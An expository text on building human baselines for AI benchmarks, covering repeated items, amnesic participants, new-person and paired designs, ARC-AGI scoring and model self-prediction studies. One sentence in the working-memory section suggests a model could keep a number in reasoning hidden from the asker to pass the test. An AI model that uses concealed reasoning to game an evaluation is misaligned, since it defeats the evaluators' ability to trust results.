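A researcher can check at the end of the session whether participants noticed the repeats. Suppose 60 participants each answer 80 questions, 20 of which appear twice, and give the same answer both times in 80% of cases. The researcher then shows them the 20 repeated questions and 20 that appeared once, and asks which ones came up twice. If they pick 30% of the repeated questions and 10% of the others, the recognition formula estimates that they noticed (0.30 − 0.10) ÷ (1 − 0.10), or about 22%, of the repeats. If they copied their earlier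 answer every time they noticed a repeat, their consistency on the other repeated questions was (0.80 − 0.22) ÷ (1 − 0.22), or about 74%. The researcher can report a range of 74% to 80%, although earlier answers may also have influenced participants without their noticing. Unlike the recognition check in a delayed retest, this one can't affect the scored answers because it comes after all of them.

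Repeats are easiest to disguise when the items look alike, as glasses of red wine and short descriptions of programming tasks do. But a participant will notice if researchers ask for her favourite ice cream flavour twice in an hour. Rewording the question as "Which flavour would you order?" makes the repeat less obvious, but a different answer may then be due to the wording.

The number of repeats also affects the score. On AwarenessBench's Self-Image questions, a model that answers vanilla seven times and chocolate three times scores 0.58. Under the same formula, a person who answers only twice scores 1 if the answers match and 0.5 if they don't. A fairer measure is the share of pairs of answers that match. The model's ten answers make 45 pairs, of which 24 match, for a score of 0.53. The researcher can compare this directly with how often people's two answers match.

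### Parallel items

Parallel items are different questions that test the same ability at the same difficulty. Participants can't reuse a remembered answer on the second question because they have never seen it.

Two questions that look equally hard may not be, so researchers usually try out a large pool of questions on a pilot group. They record what share of people get each question right and how strongly success on it correlates with success on the rest of the test. They then pair questions that have similar subjects and similar figures, and randomly assign one of each pair to form A and the other to form B.

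A new group then takes both forms, half starting with A and half with B. In this invented example, each form has 40 questions and each half of the group has 100 people.

| Order | Average on form A | Average on form B |
|---|---|---|
| A first | 24.0 | 26.0 |
| B first | 25.6 | 24.4 |

People who took A first scored two questions higher on B, which makes B look easier, but they had also had practice by then. Averaged over both orders, scores were 24.8 on A and 25.2 on B, so B is easier by only 0.4 questions. People averaged 24.2 on the form they took first and 25.8 on the one they took second, so the practice effect is 1.6 questions.

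The researcher should decide beforehand how large a difference between the forms is acceptable. If the gap between a person's two scores has a standard deviation of 4 questions, the 95% interval for the difference between the forms runs from about −0.2 to 1.0, which would just about meet a limit of one question. A much smaller study might find no significant difference only because it couldn't detect one. Scores on the two forms should also have a similar spread and correlate strongly, because tests of different abilities can easily have the same average.

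Forms that are equivalent for people may not be equivalent for a model, which might have seen some of the questions during training. Each form therefore needs its own matched model run.

Parallel items are a good way to estimate an ability. A person who gets 24 out of 40 on one form of a test and 25 on the other probably knows about 60% of this kind of material. But the two scores can't show whether she would repeat a particular answer. If she chose Sydney as the capital of Australia, asking her for the capital of Canada won't show whether she would choose Sydney again.

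The same limit applies to benchmarks that allow many independent attempts. Suppose a model gets ten attempts at each problem and passes if any of them succeeds. A person would remember her failed attempts, so a researcher might give her ten parallel problems instead. If she always solves half of the problems of this type and never solves the rest, ten fresh attempts at one randomly chosen problem would give her a 50% chance of passing. With ten different problems, her chance of solving at least one is 99.9%. The substitution inflates her score because it treats differences between problems as if they were chance differences between attempts.

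### Participants with amnesia

People with anterograde amnesia have great difficulty forming new memories that they can consciously recall. They can follow a conversation but lose track of it once something distracts them. An experimenter can therefore repeat a question after a few minutes instead of three weeks.

Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues (2001), in *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?*, studied how choosing changes preferences in patients with amnesia. People who choose between two things they like about equally tend to rate the chosen one higher afterwards and the rejected one lower. According to one explanation, cognitive dissonance theory, people feel uncomfortable about a choice that doesn't match their earlier ratings, so they adjust their attitudes to fit it. This adjustment seems to require remembering the choice.

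The study compared 12 patients with 12 people of similar age and education. Each participant ranked 15 art prints from most to least liked. After a few minutes of naming cities, they chose which of two pairs of prints they would rather hang at home. One pair contained their 4th- and 10th-ranked prints, and the other their 6th and 12th. They named more cities, ranked all the prints again, and then tried to identify the four prints and say which they had chosen.

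The gap between chosen and rejected prints widened by 2.33 ranks among the patients and 1.98 in the comparison group, not a significant difference. Of the prints they correctly identified, the comparison group correctly remembered whether they had chosen or rejected 91%, and the patients 44%, when guessing would give 50%. Lieberman and colleagues concluded that attitudes can change to fit a choice without any conscious memory of it. They acknowledged that the change could have happened at the moment of choosing, while the patients still had the choice in mind.

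The 44% memory result comes from only about a dozen judgements, because the patients identified an average of about one of the four prints each.

In 2010, Chen and Risen identified a more serious flaw, which affects most earlier experiments of this type. Izuma and Murayama (2013) explain it in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*. Suppose someone's true liking for two prints is 7.5 and 6.5 out of 10, but her ratings vary a little and both come out as 7. She will usually choose the print she really prefers. When she rates them again, her ratings will average 7.5 and 6.5, so the chosen print will seem to gain half a point and the rejected one to lose half a point, even though her tastes haven't changed. Izuma and Murayama simulated people whose tastes stayed the same and got the pattern that dissonance theory predicts.

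The remedy is a control condition in which people rate everything twice before they choose. Any apparent change between the two ratings must then be an artefact, because people hadn't chosen yet. The 2001 study included a second set of prints that nobody chose between, and their rankings barely moved. But this set can't rule out the artefact, which arises only when the experimenter uses people's choices to sort the prints into chosen and rejected.

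Chammat, El Karoui and colleagues (2017) ran the experiment with this control, using holiday destinations, in *Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory*. Their 12 patients' preferences appeared to change a lot for choices they had forgotten, but no more than in the control condition. Preferences really changed only for choices that people remembered, in both the patients and the comparison group.

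This makes the 2001 conclusion doubtful, but the newer evidence has its own weaknesses. The patients had amnestic mild cognitive impairment, a milder memory loss than the earlier patients had. They also identified only 26.8% of their choices correctly, when guessing would give 25%. By the recognition formula, they remembered about 2%, so most of the choices counted as remembered were lucky guesses. Chammat and colleagues repeated the analysis with a stricter test, which also considered whether patients felt they remembered, and got the same result. Whether the effect survives in people with severe amnesia is still unknown.

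Choosing something seems to make people with ordinary memories like it more. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies that avoided the artefact, with 2,191 participants, and found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations. In a human baseline on preference questions, someone who chooses vanilla in her first session may then like it more and be more likely to choose it again in her second, which can't happen to a model in a stateless session. If the effect depends on memory, as Chammat and colleagues found, waiting until she has forgotten the choice should remove most of it.

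### What patients can and cannot show

A study of patients can show that an ability doesn't depend on remembering an earlier event. Suppose patients who clearly can't recall their first answers still change far more of those answers when told to than they do in the neutral condition. That would show that people can anticipate their own answers without remembering them, and a few clear successes would be enough.

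Failure would be much harder to interpret, because a patient with a damaged hippocampus might also be unable to simulate her own behaviour. Ackerman cites a navigation study for the role of the hippocampus in such simulation, and it is unclear how far that study applies to answering quiz questions. A researcher could compare patients with damage to different brain regions. In the 2001 study, six patients had damage to the medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus, and six had Korsakoff's syndrome, which mainly affects other regions. With groups that small, only a very large difference would be visible.

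Small samples also make the average score imprecise. If people's true normalised lifts have a standard deviation of 0.25, the 95% interval for the average is about ±0.16 with 12 patients and ±0.06 with 60 participants.

Patients may have other impairments. Those in the 2001 study had an average IQ of 99 and normal attention scores, but individual IQs ranged from 83 to 126. A patient may also forget the instruction to change her answers, so it has to stay on the screen throughout.

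A patient can consent to take part and then forget the purpose of the study or her right to leave. The experimenter should explain these again whenever necessary, keep a written summary in front of her and stop if she seems unwilling, even if she agreed earlier. Being told repeatedly about answers she can't remember giving may also upset her.

Some sedatives, such as midazolam, can temporarily prevent healthy people from forming lasting memories while leaving them awake enough to answer questions. They don't erase memories from before the dose, so participants would have to take the drug before the first session. It would also make them drowsy and less attentive, so their first answers might not be the ones they would normally give. Giving the drug in both sessions would make the conditions equal, but the score would then describe sedated people. Sedation also requires medical supervision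 and can slow breathing, which is a lot of risk to impose on volunteers for a benchmark.

### Which method suits which task

Disguised repeats are the best of these methods for measuring consistency if the items are similar enough that people don't notice a repeat. Distinctive questions, including most questions about personal preferences, need a delay before the repeat instead. Parallel items suit accuracy scores that average over several sessions. Testing amnesic patients is most useful for finding out whether an ability requires memory at all.

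Disguising the repeat doesn't work for the Second Chance Game because the instruction to give a different answer reveals that the participant has seen the question before. She can then try to remember her answer, which she may have given only half an hour earlier, and she will watch for further repeats. Parallel items don't work either, since a new question has no earlier answer to avoid. A delay of several weeks is still the better way to estimate how well ordinary people can anticipate their own answers.

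## Using a new person for every session

In a new-person design, a different participant makes each attempt at an item, so nobody has to forget an earlier attempt. The design suits any test in which each attempt is independent of the others, such as a question that a model answers in ten stateless sessions. It can't provide a score for the Second Chance Game, because a new participant has no earlier answer of her own to avoid.

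Suppose a model answers each of 40 questions in ten separate sessions, which gives 400 answers. The researcher could have ten people each answer all 40 questions once. If that would take too long, 40 people could answer ten questions each, with software assigning the questions so that each one still gets ten answers. In both designs, no participant sees the same question twice. The software should also shuffle the question order for each person, so that practice and tiredness don't always affect the same questions. Participants shouldn't discuss the questions with people who have yet to take part, because hearing an answer beforehand would bias the results as much as remembering one from an earlier session.

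The design assumes that ten people each answering once can stand in for one person answering ten times. This assumption is harmless for average accuracy but can fail badly when the score depends on how much the answers to a single question vary.

### Between-person and within-person variation

Ten people's answers to one question differ for two reasons. People have different knowledge, tastes and abilities, which produces between-person variation. Each person might also have answered differently on another occasion, which is within-person variation. Repeated runs of one model correspond to within-person variation. The counterpart to between-person variation would be variation across different models.

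For a question with right and wrong answers, let p be the chance that a particular person gets it right on a fresh attempt, and let p̄ be the average of p over everyone. Then:

p̄(1 − p̄) = variance of p across people + average of p(1 − p)

The left side is the total variance of answers from different people. On the right, the variance of p is the between-person part and the average of p(1 − p) is the within-person part. A new-person design can measure only the total, because a single answer from each person doesn't show whether that person would give the same answer again.

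The split matters for benchmarks that give a model several attempts at each item and count the item as solved if any attempt succeeds. The table shows how often at least one of four attempts at an item would succeed for three invented groups of people, each of which would average 50% on a single attempt.

| Group | Between-person variance | Within-person variance | Four different people | One person, four fresh attempts |
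|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half always solve it, half never do | 0.25 | 0 | 94% | 50% |
| Half solve it 80% of the time, half 20% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 94% | 79% |
| Everyone solves it 50% of the time | 0 | 0.25 | 94% | 94% |

A 50% success rate on an item can mean that half of people always solve it and half never do, or that everyone has an independent 50% chance on each attempt. In both cases, four people picked at random all fail with probability 0.5⁴, or about 6%. In the first case, retries by the same person don't help, because anyone who fails once will fail every time. In the second, a retry is as good as a new person.

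A researcher who compared four attempts by one model with the results of four different people could therefore reach a false conclusion. If the model always solves the same half of the items, it scores 50% however many attempts it gets. If each person can also solve only half of the items, but a random half that differs from person to person, the four people would score 94% as a group. The 44-point difference comes from using four people and only one model.

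For this kind of score, using new people never underestimates how well one person would do with the same number of fresh attempts, and it overestimates if people differ in their chances of success. The score is instead an underestimate if people differ and the benchmark requires every attempt to succeed, as a test of reliability might. Four different people would then all succeed 6% of the time in each of the three groups, while one person would succeed four times in a row 50% of the time in the first group and 21% in the second.

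If the researcher has only one answer per person, she can estimate only a range for the "at least one of four" score. The group's average can't be lower than the single-attempt rate or higher than the score for four different people, so here it lies between 50% and 94%. The upper limit applies only to fresh attempts, because people who remember why they failed can learn from it and score higher.

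A second answer from each person would narrow the range. Suppose people retake the item after a delay, with 50% solving it each time and 34% solving it both times. The between-person variance is the share who solve it both times minus the square of the average success rate, or 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09. Another 34% fail both times, so one person with two attempts succeeds at least once 66% of the time, compared with 75% for two different people with one attempt each. If people still remembered their first attempt, the estimated between-person variance would be too large.

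### How much another person adds

The size of the between-person part depends on the task. The largest body of evidence on it comes from guessing competitions at a Dutch casino chain, analysed in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018). For seven weeks at the end of 2013, 2014 and 2015, visitors guessed how many objects were in a giant plastic champagne glass. The people with the closest guesses shared a prize of €100,000. About 160,000 people entered each year, and many guessed more than once, giving nearly 1.2 million guesses in total.

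The analysis uses the logarithm of each guess divided by the true number, so that a correct guess has an error of zero. It divides that error into three parts:

error = μ + u + v

Here μ is the error that everyone shares, such as a general tendency to guess too low. The second part, u, is one person's lasting tendency to guess higher or lower than others, and v is random noise that changes from guess to guess. If u has variance τ² and v has variance σ², the expected squared errors are:

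average of T different people: μ² + (τ² + σ²) ÷ T

average of t guesses by one person: μ² + τ² + σ² ÷ t

More guesses from the same person reduce only the noise. Using more people also reduces the effect of personal tendencies, but neither method removes the error that people share. In 2015 the geometric mean of all the guesses, the usual average for data of this shape, was still 86% too high.

Van Dolder and van den Assem found that averaging five or ten guesses from one person was less accurate than averaging one guess each from two people. Part of the benefit of repeated guessing came from people improving over the weeks. Van Dolder and van den Assem removed this effect by averaging each person's guesses in a random order, and estimated that unlimited guesses from one person were worth about as much as one guess each from 1.5 people. This implies that τ² was about twice σ², so roughly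 two thirds of the variation was between people.

With τ² = 2, σ² = 1 and no shared error, a single guess has an expected squared error of 3. Averaging ten guesses from one person reduces this to 2 + 0.1 = 2.1, while averaging one guess from each of ten people reduces it to 0.3. A model that behaved like a typical visitor would also have an error of 2.1 after ten runs. If a benchmark averaged ten answers before scoring them, this model's error would be seven times the human panel's, even though its individual answers were as good as theirs.

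The split also depends on how much time passes between guesses. The correlation between people's first and second guesses was above 0.8 when they submitted both together and about 0.5 when they submitted them several weeks apart. So some of what looks like a lasting tendency on one day is temporary, perhaps because people remember their last guess or use the same method of counting. The temporary part halved about every eight days. Once it was gone, the average of unlimited guesses from one person would be as accurate as the average of single guesses from 1.75 to 1.99 people, so the within-person variance was 75% to 99% of the between-person variance.

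This is consistent with Vul and Pashler's finding that second guesses are more independent after three weeks. With a half-life of eight days, about 16% of the temporary part would remain by then, although the half-life for trivia questions could easily be different. The casino's visitors chose when to guess again, so those who waited longer may have differed in other ways. Visitors were also free to discuss the glass with each other.

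### ARC-AGI-2 and the two human scores

The ARC-AGI benchmarks are the best-known tests to use new people on a large scale. The ARC Prize Foundation designs them to be easy for people and hard for AI systems. In an ARC-AGI-2 task, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. A person who has worked out the rule would already know it on a second attempt, so the obvious way to get another fresh attempt is to use a new person.

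*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes tests with 407 people in a conference room. Participants earned $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every task they solved. They did a short tutorial on the interface and then worked alone on randomly assigned tasks. According to ARC Prize, about nine or ten people attempted each task.

When ARC Prize (2025) launched the benchmark, it published two scores for its "human panel". The average score, 60%, measures how often a participant solved a task. The other score was 100%, because at least two people had solved every task.

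With ten people per task, the second score is almost certain to be higher. If each person has a 60% chance of solving a task, at least two of the ten will solve it 99.8% of the time. The benchmark's designers also discarded evaluation tasks that fewer than two people solved, so their selection of tasks guaranteed the 100%.

The rule lets through some tasks that most people can't do. If ten people try a task that only 20% of people can solve, there is a 62% chance that at least two of them will solve it. For a task that only 10% can solve, the chance is 26%. A task could also pass without anyone solving all of it. About a third of the tasks that people tried had more than one test grid, and a task passed if at least two participants each got one or more of its grids right within two attempts.

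No participant took the whole benchmark. ARC Prize's leaderboard evaluation set has 120 tasks, while participants attempted an average of about 26 test grids in a 90-minute session. The score of 100% is therefore for a group of people who each did part of the test. In the same table, the human score for the older ARC-AGI-1 is 98%. That appears to be an individual's score, because Chollet and colleagues report that two people took its private tasks and scored 97% and 98%. ARC-AGI-2 is harder for people than ARC-AGI-1, even though its human score in the table is slightly higher.

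Even the average depends on what the researcher counts. Chollet and colleagues report 75% when they aggregate results by task and 66% when they count attempts at individual test grids. Participants solved 62% of all the grids they attempted, including those left out of the benchmark. The launch table's 60% is for the leaderboard set, while the higher figures probably include the easier public training tasks.

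The average is the right human score to compare with a single model's. A model that solves 70% of the leaderboard tasks does better than the average participant, but it looks well below human level when compared with the 100% score. The fair way to compare models with the 100% score would be to test a panel of ten different models and give credit for each task that at least two of them solve. Ten runs of one model would be a poor substitute if that model tends to fail the same tasks across runs.

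### First-time players on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles with small turn-based games, called environments, that have no instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation describes how it tested people:

1. Members of the public came to a testing centre in San Francisco for a 90-minute session. ARC Prize did not select them for any special skill.
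2. They received $115 to $140 for taking part and $5 for each environment they solved.
3. Each person had one attempt at an environment. She could restart the current level but couldn't go back to levels she had finished.
4. After 20 minutes the staff asked her to wrap up, and after 30 they stopped her.
5. Ten people tried each environment. It was eligible for the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level.

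486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate environments. Two of the data-cleaning rules probably raised the human solve rate. A play session counted as an attempt only if it had more than 30 actions, so people who gave up almost immediately are missing. The researchers also excluded participants who rushed through environments and abandoned the hard ones to look for easier money. These exclusions are reasonable for estimating what people can do when they try, but would be a mistake for estimating what a randomly chosen person does.

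ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people solved the 25 public environments in 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. All ten players solved the easiest one, but only 2 of 14 solved the hardest. The private environments, which ARC Prize uses for official scores, are considerably harder, so the average there is probably lower. When ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the environments, it again means that each environment can be solved by someone, not that any single player can solve them all.

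The scoring rule uses the human data in a more complicated way. For each level, the researchers rank the people who completed it by how many actions they took, and the middle one sets the human baseline (with an even number of people, the slower of the middle two). The model's score on the level is:

level score = (baseline actions ÷ model's actions)²

The ratio can't exceed 1.15, a level the model doesn't finish scores zero, and later levels count for more. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%.

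People who don't finish a level don't affect its baseline. Suppose ten people try an environment and four finish the last level, three of them in 60 actions and one in 90. The baseline is 60. Under the model's scoring rule, the three fastest people would each score 100% on this level, the fourth would score 44% and the other six would score zero, for an average of 34%. A model that scored 50% would be well ahead of the average participant. The researchers calculate the baseline separately for each level, so it may come from a different person each time.

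ARC Prize originally used the second-best player on each level as the baseline. It switched to the middle player because one lucky early choice could give somebody an action count that reasoning alone could not match. Any design that uses a new person for every session has this problem. With ten people per level, the best result on each level will often be due to luck, and combining the best results gives a total that no single person achieved.

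When the benchmark was released in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for Astra in September 2026, 62.7% and 99.9%. Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels, and the 96% figure can only refer to the run that scored 99.9%. Developers have since released newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, both listed in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly ranking from late November.

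The difference between Astra's two scores comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses long conversations. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even with reasoning effort set to none. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

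Human players remembered their recent thoughts, so the Provider Adapter is closer to their situation in this respect. The Standard harness is better for comparing models with one another. Many reports, however, compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Anyone who uses new people to imitate stateless sessions also has to decide how to treat memory within a session, because a new person starts with no memory of the item but then remembers what she does.

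### Thinking of a number

Some tests depend on using separate sessions. *LLMs Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can keep a number in mind without writing it down. The researchers asked the model to think of an integer from 1 to 10 without revealing it, then inserted a reply, as if from the model, confirming that it had. They then asked a single question, such as "Is the number you're thinking of 7?" They asked about each of the ten numbers 200 times, always in a separate session.

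If the model has one number in mind in each session and answers truthfully, the ten "yes" rates must add up to 1, whichever numbers it picks most often. For example, a model that picks 7 in 40% of sessions and 3 in the other 60% would answer yes in 40% of the sessions that ask about 7, in 60% of those that ask about 3, and in none of the others.

Most of the 17 models had totals far from 1. Seven never answered yes to any number. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, had a total of 0.64. Three models had totals fairly close to 1: the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA 3.1 (0.98), the August 2024 version of GPT-4o (1.085) and the largest LLaMA 3.1 (1.195). The models answered yes most often to 7, which is also a popular choice among people.

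A total near 1 for the numbers 1 to 10 doesn't prove that a model has a number in mind. A model that answered yes at random to one question in ten would also average a total of 1. Changing the range helps distinguish the two, because the total should stay at 1 if the model has a number in mind but change with the range if it answers at random. Huang and colleagues tried several ranges on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Its total was 2.18 for numbers from 1 to 3, 1.60 for 1 to 5 and 0.08 for 1 to 20, so the result for 1 to 10 was probably a coincidence.

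The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the inserted reply gave them no chance to pick a number in their own reasoning. A newer system that keeps its reasoning between turns could write a number there, where the person asking can't see it, and would probably pass by reading it back later.

Huang and colleagues assume that people would get a total of 1, but they didn't test anyone. A new-person design would be a simple way to check. A researcher could recruit 2,000 people, ask each to think of a number from 1 to 10, and then ask each about only one number, with 200 people for every number. If everyone picked a number and answered honestly, chance alone would move the total by up to about 0.13 either way. A total of 0.6 would mean that many people hadn't picked a number, had forgotten it or weren't telling the truth.

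Using a new person for every session would give a fair human counterpart to the total, because the rates should add up to 1 for a group as well as for an individual. But the separate rates would describe only the group. If 30% of people say yes to 7, each person might pick 7 on 30% of occasions, or 30% of people might always pick it. A researcher therefore couldn't use these results to claim that a person's choices are more or less varied than a model's.

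People also don't need separate sessions to show that they have a number in mind. An experimenter can have a participant seal her written number in an envelope, then ask about all ten numbers in a row. She should say yes only to the number in the envelope. A model answering all ten questions in one session could see its earlier answers and avoid contradicting them without ever having had a number in mind.

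### Relays of people who see only notes

Sometimes a model works on one long problem over many sessions, each starting with only the notes from earlier sessions. To imitate this with people, the researcher has to use a new person for each session. Ought, a research organisation that studied how to divide difficult thinking into small pieces, ran experiments of this kind. Its *Factored Cognition* describes one, relay programming, in which people collaborated on puzzles in the style of Project Euler, a collection of mathematical problems that usually require a short computer program. One puzzle is to find the smallest cube for which exactly five rearrangements of its digits are cubes.

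By the end of 2018, Ought had a web app called Relay for such experiments (Ought, 2018). A participant opened a shared workspace, read what others had left there, and made changes until her time ran out, for example after ten minutes. The next participant continued from there. Apart from the time limit, the app did not restrict how people divided the problem, and the experimenters could give them different tools for passing on information.

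People who have worked in relays like this describe the handover as the main difficulty. Some opened a ten-page document and spent their whole turn reading it. Workers made the most progress when someone before them had left a clear next step that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Over time they developed shared shorthand and strategies for leaving notes. These are personal impressions, so they can suggest what makes a relay work but don't give a human success rate.

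Ought wanted to learn how to divide up problems, not to build a human baseline. The Relay app let participants chat with one another and look at earlier questions they had worked on, so information could travel outside the workspace. For a baseline, a researcher would have to turn off the chat and let each person work on a given problem only once. The shared shorthand is harder to deal with. Experienced participants bring it to each new problem, as a model brings what it learned in training, but first-time participants don't have it. The researcher could give everyone the same amount of practice on the same unrelated problems and report that amount.

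A relay also needs a comparison group, because a failure may only mean that the problem was too hard. One option is to compare relays of 30 people, each working for ten minutes, with people who work alone for the full five hours. If, for example, the relays solved 30% of the problems and the people working alone solved 70%, dividing the work would lower the human score by 40 percentage points. The researcher would then test a model in a chain of stateless sessions with notes, and again in one continuous session. If it solved 45% with notes and 60% in one session, dividing the work would lower its score by only 15 points.

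People read slowly, which complicates this comparison. If each of the 30 participants spends six of her ten minutes reading notes, the relay has two hours of working time instead of five. A model can read the same notes in seconds. The researcher could start the clock only once a participant has finished reading, or report reading time separately.

The other difference is that a relay uses 30 different people. One participant may know the trick that solves the puzzle, which helps the whole relay, just as four different people are more likely to solve an item than one person with four attempts. But each participant also has to decipher notes by someone who thinks differently, whereas a model reads notes written by the same model. The first effect raises the relay's score and the second lowers it, and the score can't separate them. The score can show how well a group of people solves problems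 when only notes connect them, but not how one person would do if she forgot everything every ten minutes.

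## Having one participant predict another

In a paired design, one person (the answerer) answers the questions and another (the predictor) has to predict, avoid or decode those answers. The predictor doesn't have to forget anything first, so the study can take place in one day. AI researchers pair models in a similar way to test whether a model that predicts itself well is using information about itself that other models don't have.

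### Setting up the pairs

1. Every participant answers the same 40 multiple-choice questions alone and gets no feedback.
2. The experimenter pairs the participants and tells each predictor who her partner is, or what she may know about her.
3. In a prediction task, the predictor sees each question again and picks the option she thinks her partner chose. In an avoidance task, she picks an option she thinks her partner did not choose.
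4. The experimenter compares her picks with her partner's answers.

All participants give their own answers before anyone predicts, because predicting might influence those answers. The predictor's own answers also serve as the neutral condition, since they show how often the two people differ when each answers for themselves.

A decoding task needs different material. The answerer gets a secret word and writes clues for it, and the predictor tries to guess it.

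The choice of partner affects what the score measures. Strangers can use only what they know about people in general, while friends can also use what they know about each other. But friends are often alike, so a predictor may do well by repeating her own answers. If two friends' answers match on 45% of questions, a prediction score of 47% is little evidence that either knows the other. A researcher can also pair strangers who gave similar answers to a separate set of questions. These pairs are the closest human equivalent to two copies of a model, although even identical twins have different memories and opinions.

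The experimenter also decides what the predictor sees. The predictor could see only the question, a short profile of her partner, or 20 of her partner's earlier answers. More information makes an outsider a better predictor. If the study also includes self-prediction, people who predict themselves should see 20 of their own answers, so that both groups have the same examples.

With fixed pairs, a high score could mean that the predictor is good at predicting people or that her partner is easy to predict. Rotating the pairs separates these explanations. In a group of six, each person can predict the other five, which gives 30 predictor–answerer combinations. Suppose the average score is 50%, Ana scores 8 points above average across all her partners, and predictors score 5 points above average on Ben. Ana should get 50 + 8 + 5 = 63% on Ben. If she gets 70%, the extra 7 points suggest she knows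 something about Ben in particular, although some of the difference will be chance.

### Models that predict themselves and each other

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) compared self-prediction with cross-prediction, in which one model predicts another. A typical question gave a model the start of a number sequence and asked whether the next number it wrote would be even or odd. The researchers then gave the model the sequence alone in a separate session and checked the prediction against the number it wrote. They asked about a property of the answer because a model asked for the answer itself could ignore the hypothetical wording and just continue the sequence. They didn't let the models write out any reasoning first.

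Without special training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer to each type of question. The researchers therefore trained each model further on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, then tested it on six datasets left out of this training. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

They then trained a second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour, so that both models had the same evidence but only the first was predicting itself.

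| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy when it predicts itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, so the advantage can't be due to one model being more capable. More training didn't close the gap. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

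In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about GPT-4o's own behaviour. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, the model's self-predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The model seems to have updated its self-predictions without being trained on them, which would be hard to do from memorised facts about itself.

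The advantage was limited to simple tasks. Models could not beat the most-common-answer rule when they had to predict a property of a long output, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. Models also had no advantage in predicting whether they themselves would change an answer after a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5% of the time.

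### Controlling for similarity

An outsider may also do badly because it is unlike the model it is predicting. Llama and GPT-4o differ in their training data and design, so Llama might predict itself better than GPT-4o predicts it, just as a retired teacher might predict another retired teacher better than a student would. Similarity alone could therefore produce an apparent advantage for self-prediction.

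*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) describes a test that controls for this. The test measures a model's preference between two words or two sentences in two ways. The direct measure compares the probabilities that the model gives to the words. If it gives one word a probability of 0.02 and the other 0.01, the direct preference is the difference between their natural logarithms, or 0.69. The prompted measure compares the probabilities of the replies "1" and "2" when the model is asked which word is better.

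 If a model can introspect, its prompted preferences should match its own direct preferences better than they match another model's, even when the other model is almost identical:

correlation(prompted A, direct A) > correlation(prompted A, direct B)

Song and colleagues compared 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They tested them on pairs of sentences that differ in grammar and pairs of words that could continue a text. None of the models had been specially trained to predict itself. Some pairs of models differed only in the random numbers that set their starting point before training, so they were about as similar as two different models can be.

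In the grammar test, no correlation between prompted and direct preferences exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. A model's prompted answers didn't match its own direct preferences significantly better than they matched the preferences of its near-twins or of other models in the same family. The correlation was significantly lower only with the preferences of unrelated models, by 0.03. Once the researchers controlled for similarity, they found no advantage for a model over its near-twins in either test.

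Song and colleagues suggest that the earlier positive result may be due to the fine-tuning and the lack of a control for similarity. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Binder and colleagues also found poor self-prediction before fine-tuning. Neither study fine-tuned two near-twins on the behaviour of one of them and compared their predictions, which would be a decisive test.

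A human study can control for similarity by pairing predictors with partners who agree with them to different degrees. Suppose predictors get 46% right when the pair's own answers agree on 40% of questions, and 56% right when they agree on 60%. Each extra 10 points of agreement then adds 5 points of accuracy. If people agree with their own earlier answers 80% of the time, they should predict an equally similar partner with 66% accuracy. A self-prediction score of 78% would be 12 points above that. However, few pairs of people agree on 80% of questions, so the 66% estimate assumes that the trend continues beyond the data.

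### Clues written for a fresh copy

The benchmark in *Me, Myself, and π*, called Introspect-Bench, compares models on four tasks without fine-tuning them.

| Task | What the model has to do | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | Predict a particular word of the answer it would give | 200 |
| Ethical dilemmas | Predict what it would choose after reasoning step by step | 196 |
| Prompt reconstruction | Identify which of several similar questions led to its answer | 200 |
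| Heads-Up | Guess a secret word from ten clues written in another session | 200 |

Across the tasks, models tended to predict their own behaviour better than other models did (p = 0.021, so a gap this large would be unlikely if there were no real difference). The comparison doesn't control for similarity between models, so the explanation that Song and colleagues tested could still account for the result. It also includes several closed commercial models, and Song and colleagues acknowledged that larger closed models might show an ability that theirs lacked.

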